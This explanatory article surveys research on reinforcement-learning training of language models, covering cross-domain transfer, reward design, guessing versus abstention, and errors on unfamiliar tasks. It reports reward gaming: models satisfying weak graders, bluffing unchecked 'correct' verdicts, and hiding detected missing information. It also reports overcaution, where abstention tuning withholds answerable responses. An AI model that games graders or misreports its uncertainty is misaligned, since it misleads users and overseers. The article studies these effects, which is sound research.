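In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025), training Qwen2.5-7B-Base on competition mathematics raised its average score on puzzles from 9.1 to 24.1 but lowered its average on code from 67.5 to 60.6. The puzzle average includes Knights and Knaves, in which the solver has to work out who is lying, and the code average includes MBPP, a set of short programming tasks.

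| Training | HumanEval | MBPP | Knights and Knaves | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 64.8 | 17.9 | 0.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 82.0 | 39.2 | 26.7 | 21.5 |
| Code | 80.5 | 67.4 | 13.9 | 31.2 |

Mathematics training raised the score on one programming test by 12 points and lowered the score on the other, MBPP, by 26, although both ask for short Python programs. A loss of programming skill would probably have lowered both scores. Yin and colleagues posed the questions differently and saw the MBPP score rise from 44.1 to 61.1 after mathematics training. The likely cause of the drop is the template, the fixed wording that surrounds each question. When Li and colleagues changed only the template for a model trained on puzzles, its MBPP score was 3.0 with one template and 64.4 with another.

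The gain on Zebra puzzles has a similar problem, because much of it probably came from learning to answer in the required form. Code training raised the score even more than mathematics training did, and the developer's instruction-following version of the model scored 31.5 with no extra training. The gain on Knights and Knaves is better evidence of shared logic, because mathematics training raised that score from 10.1 to 25.0 even when the researchers started from the instruction-following version.

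Even within mathematics, training on one kind of problem did not always improve performance on another. Li and colleagues also tested Countdown, a game in which the solver must reach a target number using each of the given numbers exactly once. Training on competition problems left the Countdown score near zero. Training on Countdown itself raised it to 76.6, but the score on HumanEval, a coding test, fell from 70.1 to 23.8. Training on a mix of competition problems and Countdown games brought HumanEval back to 66.5 but lowered the Countdown score somewhat. Training on mathematics, code and puzzles together gave the best overall average, though a model trained only on puzzles did best on puzzles.

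A model can have the knowledge to answer a question and still give the user a wrong answer because of how the question is worded. The earlier results on reworded questions suggest that such failures are common. A developer can fix them with a little training on varied prompts, but missing knowledge is harder to supply.

### Learning from practice and learning by imitation

Developers also teach reasoning by having a model imitate worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved as much in other areas. Gains carried over better in models trained with reinforcement learning than in those trained by imitation.

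Those models differed in many other ways, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, and the other learned from its own attempts through reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers.

| Test | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
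|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

The copy trained by practice improved on every test here, while the copy trained by imitation became much worse at following instructions. Zouak and colleagues found a more extreme case, in which the share of true theorems their model recognized under the training prompt fell from 27% to zero after it was trained to imitate a set of counterexamples.

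A possible reason is that reinforcement learning changes the model less than imitation does. It reinforces text the model already produces, whereas imitation trains the model to produce text from another source. Huan and colleagues compared the models' word choices before and after training and found much smaller shifts with reinforcement learning. The words that shifted most included "but" and "so", which connect the steps of an argument in any subject. This would be expected if the training mainly strengthened general habits.

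The size of the gains matters more than their direction, however. Reinforcement learning added 43 points on the AIME, 15 on the science questions and 11 on programming, but fewer than 3 on medical questions and less than 1 on following instructions. The model's AIME score would therefore have been a poor guide for a hospital deciding whether to use it. The researchers' summary measure, which divides the average relative gain on other tests by the gain in mathematics, can hide these differences. In the controlled comparison, it gave its highest value to another imitation-trained copy, largely because that copy had improved so little in mathematics.

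### New ability or the same ability more often

If training mostly brings out what a base model can already do, mathematics practice can improve legal analysis only as far as the base model has already learned the law. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that premise in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem.

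Suppose a base model solves each of two hard problems on 2% of its attempts. With 128 attempts at either problem, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once. Training then raises the success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. The average success rate for single attempts rises from 2% to 45%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the trained model solves only one, while the base model usually solves both.

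Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better on single attempts, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses did not seem to explain this. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a set of grade-school mathematics questions, and the base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25. They concluded that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve. In their tests, training a model to imitate a stronger one could exceed that limit.

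Later results make the limit look less general. Cheng and colleagues reproduced the crossing on the AIME with their 7-billion-parameter model, whose base version caught up at 64 attempts. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the trained version stayed ahead throughout. On Zebra puzzles, the trained models of both sizes solved problems that their base models did not. More random word choice also helped the trained models when they had many attempts, so part of the narrowing depends on a setting that users can change.

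Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested two small models on mathematics in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping*. Standard reinforcement learning improved the score at 64 attempts in seven of eight comparisons, though the base models might still have overtaken the trained ones with more attempts. Yin and colleagues pooled three years of AIME exams and found that, at 32 attempts, the mathematics-trained model scored 38.9% and the base model 33.3%. On the 2026 exam alone, however, the base model solved 11 problems and the trained model 9.

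The evidence suggests that in subjects the base model knows well, training mostly makes small models more reliable at what they could already do, which helps a lot when someone reads only one answer. Training seems more likely to add new abilities when the task is unfamiliar, the model is larger and the training covers that task. Neither effect helps much in a field that the training left out.

### The argument over a "growing chasm"

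Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks is widening. Most tests of whether AI is starting to automate AI research use tasks with easily verified results, which they think makes AI look closer to doing research than it is. In The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy attributes slower progress in areas such as writing and consulting to the lack of checkable rewards.

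The experiments on small models support this explanation. Training with checkable rewards improved open-ended work until its quality plateaued, and training on mathematics barely improved answers to medical questions. Showing that the gap is widening, however, will take several rounds of tests. Kapoor and colleagues cite rejected research papers from one round, and they plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

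People who expect the gap to close can cite the same experiments. Training on one subject often improved results in others, and in Yin and colleagues' runs, the quality of open-ended answers rose once the reward covered it. AlpacaEval scores were 34.8, 46.4 and 61.2 with 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 chat prompts, and were still rising when the training data ran out. On this view, the gap reflects what developers have chosen to reward so far, which they can change.

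Rubrics are the main way to extend training to work that an answer key can't fully grade. For a letter about a tenant's deposit, a rubric might give points for stating the legal deadline, explaining what the tenant can claim and asking for the date the lease ended. An answer key could cover only the deadline, whereas a rubric also lets training reward the model for noticing missing information.

But if the grader awards the first point to any letter that names a deadline, the model can learn to name one without getting it right, much as Mahmoud and colleagues found with weak graders. Graders also limit how much material developers can use. For GURU's science questions, Cheng and colleagues used a small model to compare answers with the key. They kept about 3,600 of 232,000 questions after removing duplicates, easy questions, doubtful ones and those outside the intended range.

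Training against AI graders may also have side effects. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, but is poor at working out what a user wants. This is one commentator's impression, and OpenAI has not published the rewards it used to train the model.

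The disagreement is about whether graders can recognize correct work in fields without an answer key. If they can, errors in law and medicine should fall as developers extend the training to those fields. If graders mostly reward work that looks correct, scores from similar graders will rise while expert reviewers keep finding the same mistakes. A rising score is therefore better evidence of improvement when the people or models doing the grading had no part in the training.

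### From small models to frontier models

Nearly all of these experiments used open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which let researchers control the training. Yin and colleagues, for example, changed only the reward, so the difference in scores has a known cause. When a company releases a new frontier model, the base model, data, rewards and amount of training may all have changed, and outsiders can't separate their effects.

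Yin and colleagues trained their models much less than DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, though. Each of their main runs used about 61,000 scored responses and took around three hours on eight graphics processors, while R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million scored responses. Yin and colleagues also limited training responses to 3,072 tokens and did not use the models' extended reasoning mode, so the models had little room to develop habits such as going back over a long argument, or to benefit from them.

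Most of the experiments also used one family of models, Alibaba's Qwen. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which Qwen models got better at mathematics even when the rewards were random or deliberately wrong, though this effect was much weaker in other families. If almost any training improves a Qwen model's mathematics, an improvement after training on chat requests or puzzles is weak evidence that those tasks taught it any. The Llama model in Yin and colleagues' tests gained much less from every kind of training, although training on chat prompts with a reward model still gave it its best scores on open-ended tasks.

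Some findings have held up as models grew. In the GURU experiments, which domains helped which others was much the same at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Yin and colleagues found the same plateau in an 8-billion-parameter model. Other findings changed within that range, such as whether the base model could catch up on the AIME. Frontier models also train on a much wider mix of tasks, so work that was outside a small experimental model's training may be inside theirs. The small experiments are useful for choosing which weaknesses to test for in a frontier model, but not for predicting its error rate.

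## Why a model rewarded only for right answers learns to guess

Any reasoning model is worth testing for guessing. When a model can't work out an answer, the most useful reply is often "I don't know" or a question about what is missing, which researchers call abstention. A model rewarded only for right answers gains nothing by abstaining, and most of the tests developers use to compare models don't reward abstention either.

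### The arithmetic of a guess

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If the model's best answer has a chance *p* of being right, giving it earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. A blind guess earns an average of 1/4 point on a four-option question and 1/365 point on a stranger's birthday, so guessing is better than abstaining in both cases. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

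If a wrong answer loses *L* points, answering with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points on average, which is more than zero only when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*).

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Answering pays when the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

The formula also gives the penalty needed for a chosen confidence threshold. A hospital that wants answers only when they are at least 90% likely to be right should set the penalty at 0.9/0.1, or 9. (For 75%, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the instructions for each question, so that the same model can answer more cautiously at 90% than at 50%. Some human exams also use penalties announced in advance, including several Indian entrance exams and, in earlier years, the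 American SAT.

AI benchmarks rarely give credit for "I don't know". Of the ten popular ones that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave none, including GPQA and the software-repair test SWE-bench. On these tests, a model that abstains when unsure will score below an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the well-known tests are scored, not just add more tests for hallucination (false statements presented as fact).

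If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Web search can supply many such facts, but when a search finds nothing, guessing still has a better chance of reward than admitting ignorance. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, co-author Santosh Vempala argued that later training could in principle remove hallucination entirely, and blamed scoring that treats "I don't know" as an error.

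### An early case from OpenAI

The choice of penalty can change which of two real models looks better. In April 2025, OpenAI published a system card, or safety report, for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). It included results on PersonQA, a set of questions on publicly known facts about people. The last three rows of the table show those results under different penalties, assuming that both published rates are shares of all questions.

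| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Hallucinations | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 47 | 59 | 36 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | 31 | 26 | −12 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 3 | −1 | −40 | −108 |

Compared with o1, the newer o3 gave 12 more right answers per 100 questions and 17 more wrong ones. It scores higher than o1 if wrong answers carry no penalty, but lower if each wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds. OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, both true and false, and said that finding the cause would take more research. The results fit the incentive explanation but do not establish it. On SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions, the gap in hallucination rates was smaller (51% for o3 and 44% for o1). A simpler explanation for o4-mini's poor results is that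 smaller models know less. All three models are now old, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones.

### How training removes "I don't know"

DeepSeek's scoring method, which compares each attempt with the others in its group, shows how a model can learn to stop saying "I don't know". Suppose a model makes four attempts at a hard problem, says "I don't know" in three of them and guesses in the fourth. If the guess is right, it gets an advantage of +1.73 and each "I don't know" gets −0.58. If the guess is wrong, all four rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from these attempts. The scoring can therefore make "I don't know" less likely relative to a guess, but never more likely.

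With a penalty, the wrong guess gets −1.73 and each "I don't know" gets +0.58, whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, which grows with the penalty. In a group with only one guess, that guess therefore scores above zero on average whenever it is right more than half the time, even if the developer intended a threshold of 90%.

Some wrong answers are not guesses in this sense. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) show mathematically that a model can get stuck giving one wrong answer every time, because it learns nothing when every attempt earns the same reward. They also examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did not, and traced most of the errors to a faulty reasoning step. They propose rewarding each sentence of the reasoning that a reference text supports and penalizing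 each one it contradicts, which requires having such a text.

### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how training on right answers affects how often models abstain. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They then gave the models problems that cannot be solved as written and told them to reply "I don't know" when they did not know the answer.

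After standard training, the models almost never abstained from answering. They had rarely abstained before training either, so the drop was large in relative terms but smaller in percentage points. For instance, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on one set of unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave the model 1 point for answering "I don't know" to those. Each cell in the table shows the figure for standard training first, then the figure for the mixed training.

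| Model | "I don't know" to unanswerable word problems | "I don't know" to unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Accuracy on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |

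The remedy worked for three models and carried over from mathematics to factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?" Most accuracy losses were under 5 points. The largest were on the 2023 AMC, a mathematics contest, where 40 questions give only a rough measure of accuracy.

The remedy failed for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. It barely learned to abstain until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the data, when its average abstention rate jumped to about 90%. A likely reason is that it almost never said "I don't know" to begin with, so training had few correct abstentions to reinforce.

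The mixed training still leaves an incentive to guess. If 10% of the problems are unanswerable and the model cannot tell which, always abstaining scores 0.1 points on average. Attempting an answer scores 0.9 times the model's chance of getting a solvable problem right, so guessing scores higher whenever that chance is above 11%. When half the problems are unanswerable, always abstaining scores at least as high as attempting an answer. This may help explain why Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% with no unanswerable problems in the training data to 45% when they made up half of it.

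Shi and colleagues measured accuracy only on mathematics, so a model that declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions may have started declining ordinary factual questions too.

### One missing phrase, four possible answers

Shi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini alter math problems to make them unanswerable. One problem originally described a blackboard with consecutive positive integers "beginning with 1". Someone erases one number, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The task is to find the erased number, which is 7. The model made this problem unanswerable by deleting the words "beginning with 1".

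The average is 602/17, so the count of remaining numbers must be a multiple of 17 for their sum to be a whole number. For each count, the erased number must be one of those on the board, which leaves four possibilities.

| Numbers on the board | Numbers remaining | Sum remaining | Erased number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 to 44 | 17 | 602 | 37 |
| 18 to 52 | 34 | 1,204 | 21 |
| 10 to 61 | 51 | 1,806 | 40 |
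| 1 to 69 | 68 | 2,408 | 7 |

The model with standard training assumed without any basis that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Its algebra was correct, so a reader who checked only the calculation would have found no mistake. The model with mixed training correctly replied "I don't know", but explained that infinitely many combinations fit, when only four do. Again, a right final answer earned the point despite wrong reasoning.

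The training data had a similar flaw. Two of the researchers reviewed 300 of the altered problems and judged about 87% of o3-mini's alterations to be correct. The models were trained to say "I don't know" to the incorrectly altered problems too.

### When information is missing

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test than altered competition problems. It contains more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets, covering unknown answers, false premises, outdated facts, matters of opinion and missing details. In one question, an owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give the dog, but doesn't mention its weight.

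In tests of 20 models, larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, even in mathematics and science. Letting a model reason for longer improved its accuracy but generally made it abstain less.

The 24% figure is weaker evidence about rewards than it looks, because both reasoning models learned by imitating another model's solutions. The Tülu 3 models allow a more direct test because their developers released a copy from each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the stage with checkable rewards lowered abstention. They used a small language model to identify abstentions, and it matched human labels 88% of the time.

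In a follow-up, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared newer reasoning models with 83 people. They tested six model families and warned each model that the question might lack information. The reasoning models were still worse at abstaining than at answering, and worse at abstaining than the people. The ordinary versions of the same models were better at abstaining than at answering. A reference to the missing information usually appeared within the first quarter of a reasoning model's reasoning, but the model then continued, often estimating the missing number.

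*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same thing in five reasoning models. One model made up a $9.99 handling charge to finish a shopping problem. Others kept reasoning until they ran out of space. When the researchers interrupted this reasoning and asked for an answer, the models correctly said "I don't know" at some point in more than half of the cases. A simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity could usually tell solvable from unsolvable problems with more than 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning.

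So these models often detect that a problem is missing information but don't report it. We would expect this from training that rewards a final number but never rewards pointing out that a number is missing. Because the models already detect the gap, the problem is easier to fix than missing knowledge would be. When Liu and colleagues monitored the internal signal and prompted the model to reconsider, the rate of correctly declining to answer altered competition problems rose from 17–54% to 61–78%. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 2.5 points.

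Tsvilodub and colleagues instead changed the reward to give credit for the right response, including abstention, and subtract up to half a point for reasoning that continues after the model has noted the missing information. A model that notices in sentence 5 that the dog's weight is missing earns 1 point if it abstains there, but 0.625 if it writes 20 sentences in total before abstaining.

Correct abstention rose by roughly 15 points or more on average, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. The reasoning became 44% shorter. A simpler reward, given only for the right response, lowered accuracy about as little, so the main benefit of the extra term was the shorter reasoning. But the same language model graded both the training and the tests, so part of the gain may come from how that model grades.

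### When a bluff pays better than an honest attempt

A reward can also encourage guessing by rewarding a claim that nobody can check. Suppose a model has to say whether a program has a bug. If it answers "buggy" and gives an input on which the program fails, running the program on that input shows whether the answer is right. If it answers "correct", passing tests cannot prove that the program has no bugs, so a reward based on tests also rewards that answer for every buggy program that passes them.

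Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied this in *Honesty Is a Race*, with a reward of *b* for the verdict "correct", which is not checked, and a reward of *r* for a counterexample that works. One of their programs should calculate a term of an arithmetic progression but uses *n* − 2 instead of *n* − 1. For the fifth term of a sequence that starts at 1 and rises by 2, it returns 7 rather than 9, so that input is a valid counterexample.

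If the model finds a working counterexample with probability *p* and earns a reward of *r* for it, trying earns *pr* on average. Calling the program correct earns *b* every time, so an honest attempt earns more on average when *pr*/*b* is above 1. One code model in the study started with a *p* of 0.735. If *r* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, the ratio is 1.47 and the model should keep making honest attempts. Raising *b* to 0.8 lowers the ratio to 0.92, and bluffing then earns more.

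The researchers tested this rule in seven conditions covering logic puzzles, code and grade-school mathematics. They counted a run as collapsed if the model ended up giving the honest verdict in 20% or fewer of the cases where bluffing was possible. Runs typically collapsed when the ratio was well below 1, and none collapsed when it was above 1.

When the ratio is just below 1, the outcome depends on whether the model improves quickly enough. Practice raises *p*, which can lift the ratio above 1 before the model stops making honest attempts. In one logic-puzzle condition with a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell at first but recovered to between 68% and 85% in all four runs. In four comparison runs, a lottery with the same average payout set the reward for each attempt, whether or not the attempt was valid. Improving therefore earned the model no extra reward, and honesty collapsed in all four.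 On harder puzzles with a ratio of 0.92, none of the three runs with a real checker recovered fully.

Even at a ratio above 1, training still pushes the model toward calling buggy programs correct, because it also includes correct programs, for which that verdict is right. At a ratio of 1.25, the code models' honesty fell nearly to zero before it began to climb. Rewarding counterexamples too heavily causes the opposite error. At a ratio of 2, both models recognized correct programs about as well as before training, but at 3 they called roughly half of them buggy. The researchers put the upper limit for these models at about 2.2.

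They suggest starting with a large reward for counterexamples and reducing it once the model has improved. On the harder logic puzzles, a model first trained with rewards only for checked answers stayed at least 67% honest under a reward that had reduced the untrained model's honesty to between 4% and 15%.

The choice between answering and saying "I don't know" has the same structure, except that "I don't know" is now the safe option. Setting *pr*/*b* to 1 gives the threshold from the earlier table, *L*/(1 + *L*). Bottman and Oblomkov tested a small model that was right on 70% of the grade-school problems it answered. With a penalty of about 3, it kept answering, although 70% is slightly below the 75% threshold. With a penalty of about 9, it ended up answering at most 3% of the problems.

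That second result shows that a penalty can make a model abstain too often. An ideal model would have kept answering the problems on which it was more than 90% reliable, and there were probably many of these among the grade-school problems. This model abstained on nearly all of them, as if it were comparing the threshold with its average success rate rather than its chance of solving each problem. A penalty can teach a model to abstain selectively only if the model can distinguish its likely successes from its likely failures. Bottman and Oblomkov also left out the standard algorithm's division by the standard deviation. They found that including it would move the threshold, so developers who use the standard algorithm can't apply these ratios directly.

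### Paying for honest confidence

A developer can have the model state its confidence and let the user choose the threshold, instead of setting one during training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average for an answer with a 50% chance |
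|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.09 |

For any answer, the average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence equals *p*, the true chance that the answer is right. That highest average is *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Some penalties for miscalibration lack this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right scores −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero scores 0. The model would then learn to give wrong answers on hard questions.

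Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs. They then tested it on six other datasets. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, and a discrimination score of 0.50 is no better than chance.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
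|---|---|---|---|
| Training task, standard reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Training task, confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Other datasets, before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Other datasets, standard reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Other datasets, confidence reward | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The confidence reward reduced accuracy very little. After standard training, the model's stated confidence was no help in identifying wrong answers. The confidence reward made it more informative, both on the training task and elsewhere. But on the unfamiliar datasets, stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average, seven times as much as on the training task. A user who acts on every answer above 90% confidence would first need to test that threshold on their own kind of question.

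### The right answers that caution removes

Training a model to abstain can also suppress answers it would have got right. In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) measured both effects using the wiki of the video game Minecraft. They gave models access to pages from before April 2025, then asked 700 questions that those pages could answer and 300 about later additions to the game. One of the 300 asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The wiki first documented that item in July 2025, so the right response is that the answer isn't in the available information.

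Trust-Align 3B, a model fine-tuned to abstain, correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the original model. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Two other models fine-tuned for abstention showed the same trade-off. Their combinations of caution and helpfulness matched or came close to the best that ordinary models reached, so the fine-tuning had made them more cautious but no better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

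Without any wiki pages, models correctly abstained on 17.1% of the unanswerable questions on average. When they received five relevant passages, the rate rose to 56.4%, and most models also attempted more of the answerable questions. But letting the models request further searches lowered the abstention rate to 46.4% and barely changed accuracy. With more searching, a model may find a passage that seems close enough to the question to use for an answer. One model, asked about an unfamiliar creature, first abstained and then answered from a passage about a different creature.

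When models had no passages to consult, turning on the reasoning mode significantly lowered correct abstention in 8 of 13 models and raised it in none. Many replies changed from "I don't know" to a denial that the thing existed. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3 32B said that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and so provided 0 points, when it actually provides 4. Thakur and colleagues count such denials as failures, and their finding about reasoning changes if denials count as abstentions. For someone asking about a new law or a newly approved drug, a confident denial could do as much harm as an invented answer.

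How cautious a model should be depends on how much harm its errors do. If fine-tuning makes a model withhold ten right answers for every five wrong ones it prevents, the added caution is worthwhile only when a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a right answer does good.

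## How the errors themselves change on unfamiliar tasks

On unfamiliar tasks, models often misread the problem but do the arithmetic correctly. Repeating the calculation, which would expose a slip in long multiplication, won't reveal this kind of error before someone acts on the answer.

### Taking a new task for a familiar one

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation built to test how AI agents cope with novelty. The player gets no instructions and has to find out the rules and the goal by trying things. In the launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported that humans could solve every game.

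In spring 2026, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Its report, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, found that both models repeatedly mistook the new games for old ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes GPT-5.5 reasoning that a game based on key combinations might be like Breakout, with bricks and a paddle. The model then wasted moves on that theory. This probably happens because the training text contains a great deal about Breakout and nothing about a game that didn't exist yet, so a slight resemblance on the screen is enough to bring up the wrong rules.

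In the most common failure, the model worked out what individual actions did but didn't combine them. In a game about copying a pattern, for example, Opus had noticed by its fourth step that one action turned a container and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint, but it never used the two together to paint the pattern.

Winning a level could make a misreading worse. In another game, Opus misread a click as teleporting its character, but it cleared the first level in 37 actions because the mistake happened not to matter in that layout. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking targets and never recovered. The wrong method had worked on the first level, much as attempt D matched the answer key in the multiplication example.

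These scores went out of date within months.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's rules in a logical shorthand, and it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

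The test setup caused part of the original weakness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The software also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old moves instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. A model that has lost its reasons for adopting a theory will have trouble dropping it, so the spring analysis probably understated the models' ability to learn from experience.

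The setup doesn't explain everything, since later models also improved greatly on the standard setup. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI trained its models on similar games, which would have brought the task inside the training domain, or whether the models became better at unfamiliar games. Either way, it would be rash to expect equally fast improvement in legal advice, which is harder to check automatically than whether a player has won a game.

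### Familiar problems with small changes

A model can also fail on a problem that looks almost exactly like one it has practiced. For example, six people can stand in a row in 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 ways, and the same method works for seven people. If two of the six refuse to stand next to each other, the answer is 480, because 240 of the arrangements put those two together, but a model that solves the familiar problem instead will answer 720.

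*MATH-Perturb* (2025) calls the first kind of change a simple perturbation and the second a hard perturbation, in which the original line of reasoning no longer works. Older tests mostly made simple changes, and current models handle those well. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), changing the names and numbers in 1,000 grade-school problems lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score by only 1.3 points. Its score was no steadier when it wrote and ran code instead of reasoning in words.

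Models differ more when the problems are changed in stranger ways. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of AIME problems in 13 ways. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, while two smaller open models, which had done well on the original problems, lost 47% and 53%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but it had refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, and a refusal is at least visible to the user.

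The strongest models still fail under some conditions. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on long chains of statements about who is in front of or behind whom, each in two logically equivalent wordings. With medium or high reasoning effort, the model was nearly perfect on chains of up to 1,024 steps. At 2,048 steps, even with high effort, it got 94% right in the original wording and 65% in the other. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated typos lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by an average of 14.7 points with its thinking mode on, the largest drop of any frontier configuration tested. On clean text, thinking mode made almost no difference to its accuracy. The test had only 100 questions, so the ranking is less certain than the existence of a drop.

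Rewording a problem can also lead a model to correctly solve a different one. In a sealed second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 did exactly this until the researchers restated the rules as a menu of options. Its bids then missed the true value by 8.7 on average. According to the paper, frontier models typically fail by producing a formally correct derivation for the wrong auction. GPT-5 bid correctly under both descriptions.

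### An irrelevant paragraph

Exam problems usually contain only the information needed to solve them, so training on them gives a model little practice in ignoring irrelevant details. A client's file or a patient's record contains many such details.

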